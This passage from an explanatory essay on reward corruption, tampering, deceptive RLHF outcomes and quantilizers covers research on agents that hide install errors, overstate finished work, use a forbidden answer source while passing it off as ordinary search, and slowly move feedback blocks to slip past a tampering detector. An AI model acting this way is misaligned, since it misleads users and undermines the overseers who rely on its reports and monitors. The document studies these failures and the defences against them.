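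Hajiabolhassan and Ortner also show that if an inferior policy meets the threshold, no learner that does well on every problem can have both bounded satisficing regret and ordinary regret that grows more slowly than T. To be sure of finding the 90% route, the courier has to keep trying the 40% one from time to time. A courier who stops risks staying on the 70% route and losing 0.2 points per delivery forever.

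### When the reward is wrong

All of these bounds assume that the observed reward is an unbiased measure of quality. If the courier's employer judges deliveries by counting scans, SELECT would settle on scanning every parcel at the depot. Its measured satisficing regret would be zero, and more trials would only strengthen the estimate that this action meets the threshold. Constant satisficing regret is therefore not evidence against specification gaming, and guarantees for corrupted rewards need further assumptions about the corruption.

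The threshold can even make the problem last longer, because an agent that has settled on a gamed option has no reason to look further, whereas a maximizing agent would leave it if it found one with a higher score.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Learning by trial and error also assumes that the agent survives its errors. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner explicitly assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. That assumption doesn't hold in the courier example, because the courier can't recover from driving into the river.

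*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which, so no learner can guarantee a good result. Some definitions of regret don't capture this because they compare the agent's reward only with the best reward still possible in the states it reached. Under those definitions, an agent in Hell has no further regret, since every action there is equally bad.

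An agent can avoid such gambles if it can ask someone who knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent sees a description of its situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

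This standard is demanding because the payoffs are multiplied. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has an average loss of only 0.001, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Total regret therefore has to approach zero as T grows, while ordinary learning only requires this of average regret.

The agent needs some way to learn from answers about other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with an error of at most L times the distance between the two. They proved that even under this assumption, any agent that asks in only a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case regret approaching 1, so in that case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with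 its own safe action. The agent can't ask about most regions, so it has to guess, and the small risks from each guess add up.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. The agent proposes an action using a learner trained on the mentor's past answers. It then finds the most similar past situation in which it asked and the mentor took that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep training the learner.

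This is the same kind of rule as L(a) ≥ τ. The distance to a past answer gives a lower bound on how safe the action is compared with the mentor's choice, and the learner asks the mentor when that bound is too low. The learner keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

If n numbers describe a situation, the regret over T steps is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With n = 1 and a million steps, the regret is 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps. With n = 10, the regret is about 0.5 and the agent asks about 720,000 questions. Constants and logarithms would change these figures, but as n grows, the guarantee weakens and the agent asks about most steps. The 2025 paper lowers the number of questions to the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with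 a slightly weaker bound on regret. With n = 10, that is still about 530,000 questions.

The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Plaut and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions, an agent can approach the mentor's average reward while asking the mentor for help less and less often, even if some actions are irreversible and the agent never sees the same state twice. The agent and mentor start in the same state and then act separately, so an agent that gets permanently stuck with low rewards is still compared with a mentor that may have avoided that trap.

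Without a mentor, the agent can still decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025) showed in *Learning When Not to Learn* that such an agent can learn with average regret that approaches zero if its situations are independent draws from one distribution. If every situation is far from anything familiar, it cannot do this, because it has no safe place to start exploring.

The guarantees with a mentor measure regret against what the mentor would do, so they don't count the mentor's own bad choices. If the mentor would also scan parcels at the depot, an agent that copies the mentor perfectly has zero regret. The theorems also assume that the mentor's action depends only on what the agent observes. If the mentor can see the river and the agent can't, a dangerous morning can look just like a safe one to the agent, and it won't ask for help because the situation seems familiar.

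## What if the evidence of success can be false?

An agent that learns from its results needs accurate information about them. But a sensor can fail, a scoring program can have a bug, and an agent can interfere with whatever measures its performance. Random errors average out over many trials, but systematic ones, such as counting parcels as delivered when they have only been scanned at the depot, don't.

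### True and observed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this problem by giving each state two rewards between 0 and 1. The true reward R(s) is what the designer cares about, and the observed reward R̂(s) is what the agent receives. A corruption function C_s, which can differ from state to state, turns one into the other:

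R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

In many states, the observed reward equals the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. The boat-racing agent's lagoon is another corrupt state. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it never observes the true reward directly. Regret here is measured in true reward, not observed reward.

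The problem would be much easier if observed rewards were always close to the true ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in all their examples, because a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and little or no true reward.

### Every world has a twin

Suppose the courier can work in either of two villages, and an app reports each evening how well the day went. It always reports 0 in the east village and 1 in the west village. If the app is right, a day in the west is worth 1 point and a day in the east is worth nothing. If the app is wrong in both villages, these values are reversed. The courier sees the same reports in either case, and so behaves the same way. A courier who spends n of 100 days in the west loses 100 − n points if the app is right and n points if it is wrong. These losses add up to 100, so one of them must be at least 50. The worst possible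 plan can lose 100 points, so no plan can cut the worst-case loss by more than half. Choosing a village by coin toss each morning achieves that on average.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the same holds in any environment if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Each world then has a twin in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same. A policy therefore acts identically in both worlds, and over t steps its true rewards in the two add up to t.

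Let M be the highest total any policy could earn in the first world, m the lowest, and G the total the agent's policy earns. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the twin, the best possible total is t − m and the agent earns t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. When the first world is the one where M − m is largest, M − m is the most any policy can lose, which gives the theorem.

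The rule L(a) ≥ τ doesn't solve this problem. If any corruption is possible, every state's true reward could be zero, so L(a) is zero for every action and the agent always falls back.

### Why seeking the true reward is not enough

Total uncertainty about the corruption is an extreme assumption. But Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can still do almost as badly as possible when only a few states are corrupt, good states are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. This is true even if the agent treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, rather than as its goal, and reasons correctly from that evidence.

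Suppose there are ten villages, and the app reports 0.1 in the first, 0.2 in the second and so on up to 1 in the tenth. The courier knows at most two reports are false and thinks each is probably right. The courier sensibly concludes that the tenth village is best and settles there. But in one of the worlds that fit the evidence, the app has swapped the reports for the best and worst villages. The courier then earns 0.1 a day instead of 1. With n villages, the loss in this case is 1 − 1/n a day. Further visits don't help, because the only evidence about each village is the report from that village.

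This is a worst case, and if false reports fell on villages at random, the courier would usually do well. But an agent that seeks high observed rewards tends to find the places where something inflates them. Everitt and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that maximizes observed reward, on a grid of 25 tiles. Four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. After a million steps, the average observed reward was 0.92 and the average true reward was less than 0.01. A quantilizer did much better in the same test because most of the tiles with high observed rewards also had high true rewards.

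### Observing a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward it observes there is falsely high, it has no other evidence to correct the error. With decoupled feedback, the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, a robot could go to the kitchen and ask a person there whether standing in the shower is useful.

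The paper's smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state can give false information about any state's reward, including its own.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
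| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, every answer except (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent can identify the true rewards. This works because the two sets of observations agree. If they disagreed, the agent would need a third set to determine which was correct.

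The general theorem therefore requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, at most q observations are false, so the majority must be right. When this requirement is met, the agent can learn every state's true reward, and if it seeks true reward, its average regret approaches zero. The theorem guarantees only that learning takes a finite time. For a grid of 25 tiles with five actions, the bound in the proof is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, mainly because the agent in the proof moves at random.

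So a check on a situation must come from outside it. A scanner in the courier's hand can't show whether the courier is misusing it, however many scans it records, but a phone call from the office to the customer can. Everitt and colleagues argue that careful human evaluations can meet this condition if the agent receives them somewhere safe, such as the laboratory. Stories about good and bad behaviour could meet it too, because a story about any situation can be told almost anywhere. Watching an expert act is less reliable, because the expert's actions reveal the value only of states the expert can easily reach.

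The majority vote works only if the errors come from the place where the agent makes the observation. If five customers all believe the same false rumour about a courier, asking all five doesn't help. The theorem also requires the agent to know which state it is in, and Everitt and colleagues leave the case of a hidden state open.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to individual actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks an overseer to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

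Suppose pressing a button adds 10 points to whatever rating comes next. If the agent got ratings for the actions it took, it would learn to press the button. With the independent draw, the extra 10 points go to whichever action the agent happened to ask about, so on average they don't favour pressing the button over any other action.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks.

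| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6% probably reflects accidental contact with the blocks. Decoupling brought the tampering rate down to the same level, although most of the improvement came earlier, from switching to approval. An overseer who approves an action has already considered its long-term effects, so the agent doesn't learn to set up future opportunities to tamper. In a second, Q-learning version of the experiment, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. *MONA* (2025) similarly uses advance approval against multi-step reward hacking. Its agent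 gets no extra reward when a scheme later succeeds, so training doesn't reinforce schemes that the overseer doesn't understand.

A checker that learns from past cheating can miss cheating by an agent trained against it. When Uesato and colleagues tried the detector on an ordinary tampering agent, it raised the alarm in 98% of episodes. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the alarm in 46% of episodes.

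The theorem behind decoupled approval assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. An assistant that persuades its user to prefer one kind of answer would violate this assumption. The overseer also has to judge actions correctly. In the experiment it could, because it was a network trained on the true rewards.

### When the evaluator sees only the log

Real evaluators often can't see everything an agent does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, people compare pairs of behaviours, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent learns to maximize it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what the agent learns when people see only part of each behaviour. In their model, the person forms a belief about what happened and prefers A to B with probability

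1 / (1 + e^(−β × (apparent value of A − apparent value of B)))

where β measures how consistently the person chooses. The apparent value is the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by the person's belief. If the same events always produce the same observations, the fitted reward function measures how good a behaviour looks, and the agent learns to look good.

In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The user sees only a log. The driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can extend its command with a short instruction that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts a further r points. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the user can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the driver or hid a failure.

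The table compares two cases, both with r = 1. In case 1, the installation succeeds 50% of the time, and a user who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In case 2, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and such a user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90%.

| After installing the driver | Case 1: true value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: true value | Case 2: apparent value |
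|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the assistant learns to hide errors. A visible failure leaves the user with a total of −4, while a silent log appears to be worth 1 − p(5 + r), where p is the user's suspicion. Hiding an error therefore looks better than leaving it in the log whenever p is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here, so only a very suspicious user removes the incentive to hide.

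But suspicion causes a different problem in case 2, where the best action is to stop. The user would take silence for a hidden failure, which looks worse than an honest record of failure, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail. When the chance of success is below a third but not zero, standard RLHF never trains the assistant to stop, however suspicious the user is.

A threshold on apparent value helps only if honest work can reach it. In case 1, logging and hiding both pass a threshold of 3, and both have a true value of at least 3. With a threshold of 4, only hiding passes, even though its true value is 3.

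### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the best one. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its behaviour looks better than it is, where cases that look worse than they are count as zero. Its underestimation error is the same measure for behaviour that looks worse than it is.

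- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true value.

The assistant shows deceptive inflation in case 1 and overjustification in case 2. An agent that overjustifies gives the evaluator accurate information but sacrifices too much to do so. The paper compares such an agent to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

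They proved that at least one of these failures must occur if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best and the truly best policy doesn't look the best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It uses the fact that

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error than the best policy, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which makes it a case of overjustification.

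### Can the training program allow for the user's limited view?

If users reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how an agent behaved, its policy's apparent value would equal its true value. An agent known to hide every error would gain nothing from a log that showed no errors. Missing information therefore does harm by giving users wrong beliefs about the agent. Since users won't have this knowledge, Lang and colleagues tried giving the training program a model of what the user sees and believes, so it could interpret the feedback correctly.

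They tested this with a simulated user in the two CUDA cases and two others. In the other two, an assistant has installed Python and can also install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal log shows nothing about NumPy if it installs successfully, while a longer log shows the success but annoys the user. NumPy installs successfully half the time. When the log shows nothing about NumPy, a trusting user thinks there is a 90% chance that it installed successfully, and a doubtful user thinks there is a 10% chance.

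| Case | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the user's view | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, case 1 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, case 2 | Tries CUDA, logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, trusting user | Skips NumPy | Installs with normal log | Installs with normal log |
| NumPy, doubtful user | Installs with long log | Installs with normal log | Installs with normal log |

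Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, while modelling the user's view gave the best policy in three. More data would not fix the remaining failure, because when CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The feedback reveals only an average of the two outcomes' values. If the user considers them equally likely, adding 100 points to one and subtracting 100 from the other leaves every comparison unchanged. A program that selects the wrong reward function may then train the assistant to hide errors. The same ambiguity exists in the second CUDA case, where Lang and colleagues attribute the good result to luck.

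In general, two reward functions are indistinguishable if the apparent values they give to every possible log differ by the same constant. For the NumPy problem, this never leaves doubt about which policy is best. Small errors in the model of the user's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity. If there is, some of the reward functions that fit the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

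The experiments gave the program the user's exact beliefs, which nobody has for a real person. People also don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead model beliefs about broader features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. If an evaluator wrongly believes that it has, the program can attribute the approval to grasping rather than to what the hand did. They show that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the possible observations linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur. The program doesn't need the exact belief model, as long as its own model can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

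*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result. If an evaluator makes mistakes during training and an agent can learn to predict them, every "robustly capable" agent will end up reporting what the evaluator believes rather than what is true. The theorem doesn't apply if the evaluator stops making such mistakes, so it is often better to show the evaluator more. For the simulated hand that hovered in front of the object, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

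Even an evaluator who sees everything can misjudge the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, because a user may be happy with a conversation and then suffer from acting on it. It simulates the consequences and then asks for feedback.

### Tests on language models

Coding and research agents now do long tasks and then summarize what they did, so an evaluator who reads only the summary is in the same position as the user with the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that leading models often leave requested work undone and overstate what they have finished. It suggests that graders who reward convincing summaries may be one cause. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes the quality of the work from the accuracy of the report. An agent can report an unfinished task honestly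 or describe successful work inaccurately, so a checker has to test both. The paper also mentions a model trained to predict the output of software tools, which got better scores from its judge by adding assurances of success to its predictions without making them more accurate.

Some evidence suggests that training makes a model's honesty depend on what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run and changed what each believed about its grader. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap between the two conditions was much wider for the late version, which broke the promise 9% of the time when it believed the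 grader rewarded honesty.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested the prediction of Lang and colleagues more directly. They trained three small models to answer questions by searching, and gave them access to a forbidden source of correct answers. The reward depended on the answer, not on how the model found it. The models used the forbidden source on fewer than 1% of questions before training and on nearly all of them afterwards. On 5% to 15% of questions, they passed the result off as coming from an ordinary search. The results were less clear in a role-playing test where models could admit or conceal their mistakes and hidden motives, as training raised the rate of deception slightly in one model and lowered it in the other two.

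They then added a monitor, a separate model that reads the full record of what the agent did and cites evidence of cheating. Another model checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward for each claim that is confirmed. With this system, use of the forbidden source fell to practically zero in all three trained models. Those models also answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the source, up from 16% to 33% before any training.

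The monitor had to keep learning. When Li and colleagues used a fixed monitor that only gave a verdict, the three models still used the forbidden source on 37% to 100% of questions. Once a deceptive answer got past the fixed monitor, training reinforced it. A learning monitor with 3 billion parameters worked about as well on an 8-billion-parameter agent as one of the agent's own size, so the monitor could be weaker than the agent. But it could read a record of everything the agent did, including every use of the forbidden source. If the record left out some of the agent's actions, the monitor would have no evidence of them to cite.

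## Does picking at random among high-scoring actions limit the harm?

When nobody can tell which high scores are false, a designer can still limit how hard an agent pursues them. A quantilizer does this by ranking the actions in a trusted base distribution by their proxy scores, then picking at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution usually describes what people do. With q = 0.1, the agent picks from the highest-scoring 10% of the things a person might do.

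Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer design in 2015. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her paper, gives the example of an AI system meant to cure cancer, which could reduce cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. This plan might score very high, but hardly anyone would try it, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would be unlikely to choose it.

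### How the draw works

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a proxy that is useful on ordinary actions but fails on the highest-scoring ones. A language model can give three answers to a prompt, and the rarest has the highest score and the lowest quality. The last column adds what a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do.

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Proxy score | Probability under a 0.1-quantilizer |
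|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 | 80% |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0% |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 | 20% |

The quantilizer samples from the highest-scoring 10% of the base distribution. Answer C makes up 2 percentage points of that and answer A the other 8, so the quantilizer gives C 20% of the time and A 80% of the time. The average quality is then 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the base distribution and 0.40 for a maximizer, which always gives answer C. With q = 0.5 the average rises to 0.88. With q = 0.02 or less, the quantilizer also always gives answer C.

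In general, let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions inside the top fraction have Q(a) = D(a)/q, actions below it have Q(a) = 0, and an action that straddles the cutoff falls somewhere in between. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

A 0.1-quantilizer never makes an action more than 10 times as likely as it was, and a 0.01-quantilizer never more than 100 times.

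### The limit on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the amount by which the proxy overstates its true value, and suppose it is never negative. Then

expected hidden cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]c(a) = (1/q) × base cost

where the base cost is the average hidden cost under the base distribution. If the base cost is 0.02, the expected hidden cost is at most 0.2 for q = 0.1 and at most 2 for q = 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are costly, or why.

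Suppose the courier plans each day by copying one of 100 days worked by experienced couriers, all equally likely under the base distribution. The proxy gives these days scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. On the top-scoring day, the courier who worked it scanned every parcel at the depot and delivered none, at a hidden cost of 2. The other 99 days have no hidden cost, so the base cost is 0.02.

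| q | Average proxy score | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies any day) | 0.505 | 0.02 | 0.485 |
| 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.04 | 0.715 |
| 0.2 | 0.905 | 0.10 | 0.805 |
| 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.20 | 0.755 |
| 0.01 (copies the top day) | 1.000 | 2.00 | −1.000 |

This is the worst case for a base cost of 0.02, because all the cost falls on the highest-scoring day. If the cheating had happened on a low-scoring day, a quantilizer with a small q would never copy it.

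The best q here is 0.2, but a designer must know the base cost to work that out. If the day at the depot had a hidden cost of 8 instead of 2, the base cost would be 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then average 0.155, well below the 0.425 from copying days at random.

Unlike the rule L(a) ≥ τ, a quantilizer doesn't verify individual actions. Its guarantee applies only to the distribution it draws from. With q = 0.1, the courier scans every parcel at the depot on one day in ten, and nothing in the design detects or prevents this. The hidden cost is 2 on those days and 0.2 on average. For an irreversible disaster, the guarantee amounts to a limit on its probability. If people would cause the disaster in one decision out of a million, a 0.01-quantilizer causes it in at most one out of ten thousand.

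### Why no other rule guarantees more

If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and all of the hidden harm comes from that action, then the rule's expected harm is more than 1/q times that of the base distribution. So a rule that keeps expected harm within that limit, whichever actions cause the harm, must obey Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a. The quantilizer has the highest average proxy score of the rules that obey this bound, because it gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the bound allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

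A rule that always takes the "best" action does badly by this standard. If people take that action once in a million decisions, it could have a hidden cost of 20,000 and still add only 0.02 to the base cost. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so its possible cost has no limit.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this also applies to agents that score each action on a mixture of the proxy and the action's resemblance to human behaviour, then take the highest-scoring one. Such an agent still puts all its probability on one action, even though it may look cautious.

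### Choosing among places with false rewards

Everitt and colleagues proved a related result for agents whose observed rewards are false in some states. Their quantilizer visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. Let |S| be the number of states and let q now be the largest number of them that can be corrupt, instead of a fraction. With δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), the average regret per step is at most

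1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

Suppose the courier's app covers 100 villages and at most 4 of its reports are false, so δ is 0.8. The app rates at least 20 villages at 0.8 or more, and at most 4 of those ratings are false, so a courier who picks among these villages at random has at least an 80% chance of choosing one that is really worth 0.8 or more. The courier's average is then at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a day, and the regret is at most 0.36. Under the same assumptions, a maximizer can lose 0.99 a day by settling in the worst village because the app falsely reports it as the best.

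These assumptions make the environment easy. The agent must be able to reach any state from any other and stay there. Good states must also be common. For every level δ, at most a share δ of the states may be worth less than δ, so at least half must be worth 0.5 or more. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that outside bandits and toy problems, agents usually can't earn reward by staying in one place. They think a weaker version of the assumption about good states may often hold, since there are usually many ways to earn reward.

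Picking at random helps only because false rewards tend to be in the states a maximizer seeks out. The result also depends on whether the agent picks among actions or among states. In one of the paper's examples, a single action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks actions partly at random spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state because most actions lead there. A quantilizer that picks between the two states ends up in the good one half the time.

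Everitt and colleagues also describe a version for agents that have to keep moving. It chooses among policies and favours those that earn reward in many different states, because those states are unlikely to all be corrupt. The regret bound is much weaker for this version because an agent that spends most of its time travelling earns little in any one state, which forces δ close to zero. The method also has to estimate the value of every policy, so they present it as a theoretical construction rather than a practical algorithm.

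Their experiments used the simple version on the 25-tile grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile. One, two or four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the other uncorrupted tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax is a form of Q-learning that takes actions with higher estimated values more often, instead of nearly always taking the one with the highest estimate.

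| Good tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With two or four good tiles, the quantilizer earned about as much as a fair draw would. A fair draw lands on a good tile two times in three when there are two, earning 0.6 on average, and four times in five when there are four, earning 0.72. The threshold shouldn't matter, since no tile had an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9. With one good tile, a fair draw would earn 0.45. The quantilizer's 0.05 is much too low to be bad luck over 100 runs, so something in that experiment probably favoured the corrupt tile.

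Runs tended to end on either a good tile or the corrupt one, so the averages combine two very different outcomes, with standard deviations as high as 0.45. The theorem didn't cover these grids because most of their tiles were poor. With one or two good tiles, the quantilizer scored below the 0.64 it would be guaranteed in an easy environment with one corrupt state out of 25.

Everitt and colleagues expect quantilization to work well in the boat race. A quantilizer that gives up the 20% advantage of circling in the lagoon could choose from many different policies that win the race.

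### A test with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks that people had already demonstrated. In each one, the proxy left out something the designer wanted.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True objective | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | 901 | How far to the right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
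| Make a one-legged robot hop | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Play video pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

Nobody knows the exact distribution of human play, so Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate them. A second network imitated all the demonstrations, which is the same as quantilizing with q = 1. The maximizers were standard reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy.

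In all three tasks, the maximizers scored high on the proxy and low on the true objective. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true objective every time, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task with q = 0.01. With a larger q they hopped about as well as the imitator, and in the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than it.

The hopping task suited quantilizing because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so selecting by the proxy selected better demonstrations. In theory, Pinball should have suited it best. It is the only one of the three tasks where the guarantee limiting harm applies, because the hidden part of the reward can only be a penalty. Yet lowering q in Pinball didn't clearly raise even the game score.

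Carey mentions two sources of error that the theorems don't account for. The agent has only a sample of human behaviour, and the network imitates that behaviour imperfectly. Both errors get worse as q shrinks. The top 1% of the hopping demonstrations is 38 attempts, but the top 1% of the pinball games is about 4, which is probably too few to teach a network anything. The tests are small, with five training runs per setting. They give much stronger support for staying close to human behaviour than for using the proxy to choose among the things people do.

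### When copying or maximizing is safer

The guaranteed limit on harm assumes that the proxy may overstate an action's value but never understates it. Carey worked out what happens without this assumption, using a model in which an action's true value is its proxy score plus a hidden effect that can be good or bad. The model assumes that the average hidden effect of what people do is no worse than −k.

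| Hidden effects | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Can be very bad, but good ones are limited | Quantilizer |
| Can be very good, but bad ones are limited | Maximizer or imitator |
| No limit either way | Imitator |

Even in the first case, hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. If no hidden effect is better than +c, a quantilizer's average hidden effect is at least

−k/q − [(1 − q)/q]c

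With k = 0.02 and q = 0.1, this is −0.2 if c is zero but −1.1 if c is 0.1. Suppose that on 99 of the 100 recorded days, couriers looked in on elderly customers, a benefit worth 0.1 a day that the score didn't count. The remaining day, which scored highest, could then have a hidden cost of 11.9, and the average hidden effect would still be only −0.02, because the benefits on the other days offset most of that cost. A quantilizer picks from only the ten top-scoring days, which include the harmful day and just nine of the others, so its average hidden effect is −1.1.

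If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits aren't, quantilizing is never the best choice. Suppose no hidden effect is worse than −0.3. A maximizer, which takes the top-scoring day, is guaranteed at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while an imitator is guaranteed 0.485. If hidden effects can be as bad as −2, the maximizer is guaranteed only −1, and the courier should imitate. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is guaranteed 0.655 in the first case and −1.045 in the second, slightly less than the maximizer both times. In its worst case, every action it might take has the full hidden loss, and the human average stays respectable only because some action it never takes has an enormous hidden benefit.

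When hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If a rule makes one action even slightly more common and another less common, the first might do huge hidden harm that the second's huge hidden benefit used to cancel. MIRI lists a similar result of Taylor's, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

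I think the first case fits many narrow tasks fairly well, such as pinball, where the score counts nearly everything good a player can do. It is a poor fit for an agent that deals with the public all day, because much of the good people do at work is never scored.

### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer is only as safe as the distribution it starts from, and nobody has a list of human actions with their true probabilities. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, calls the design more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build.

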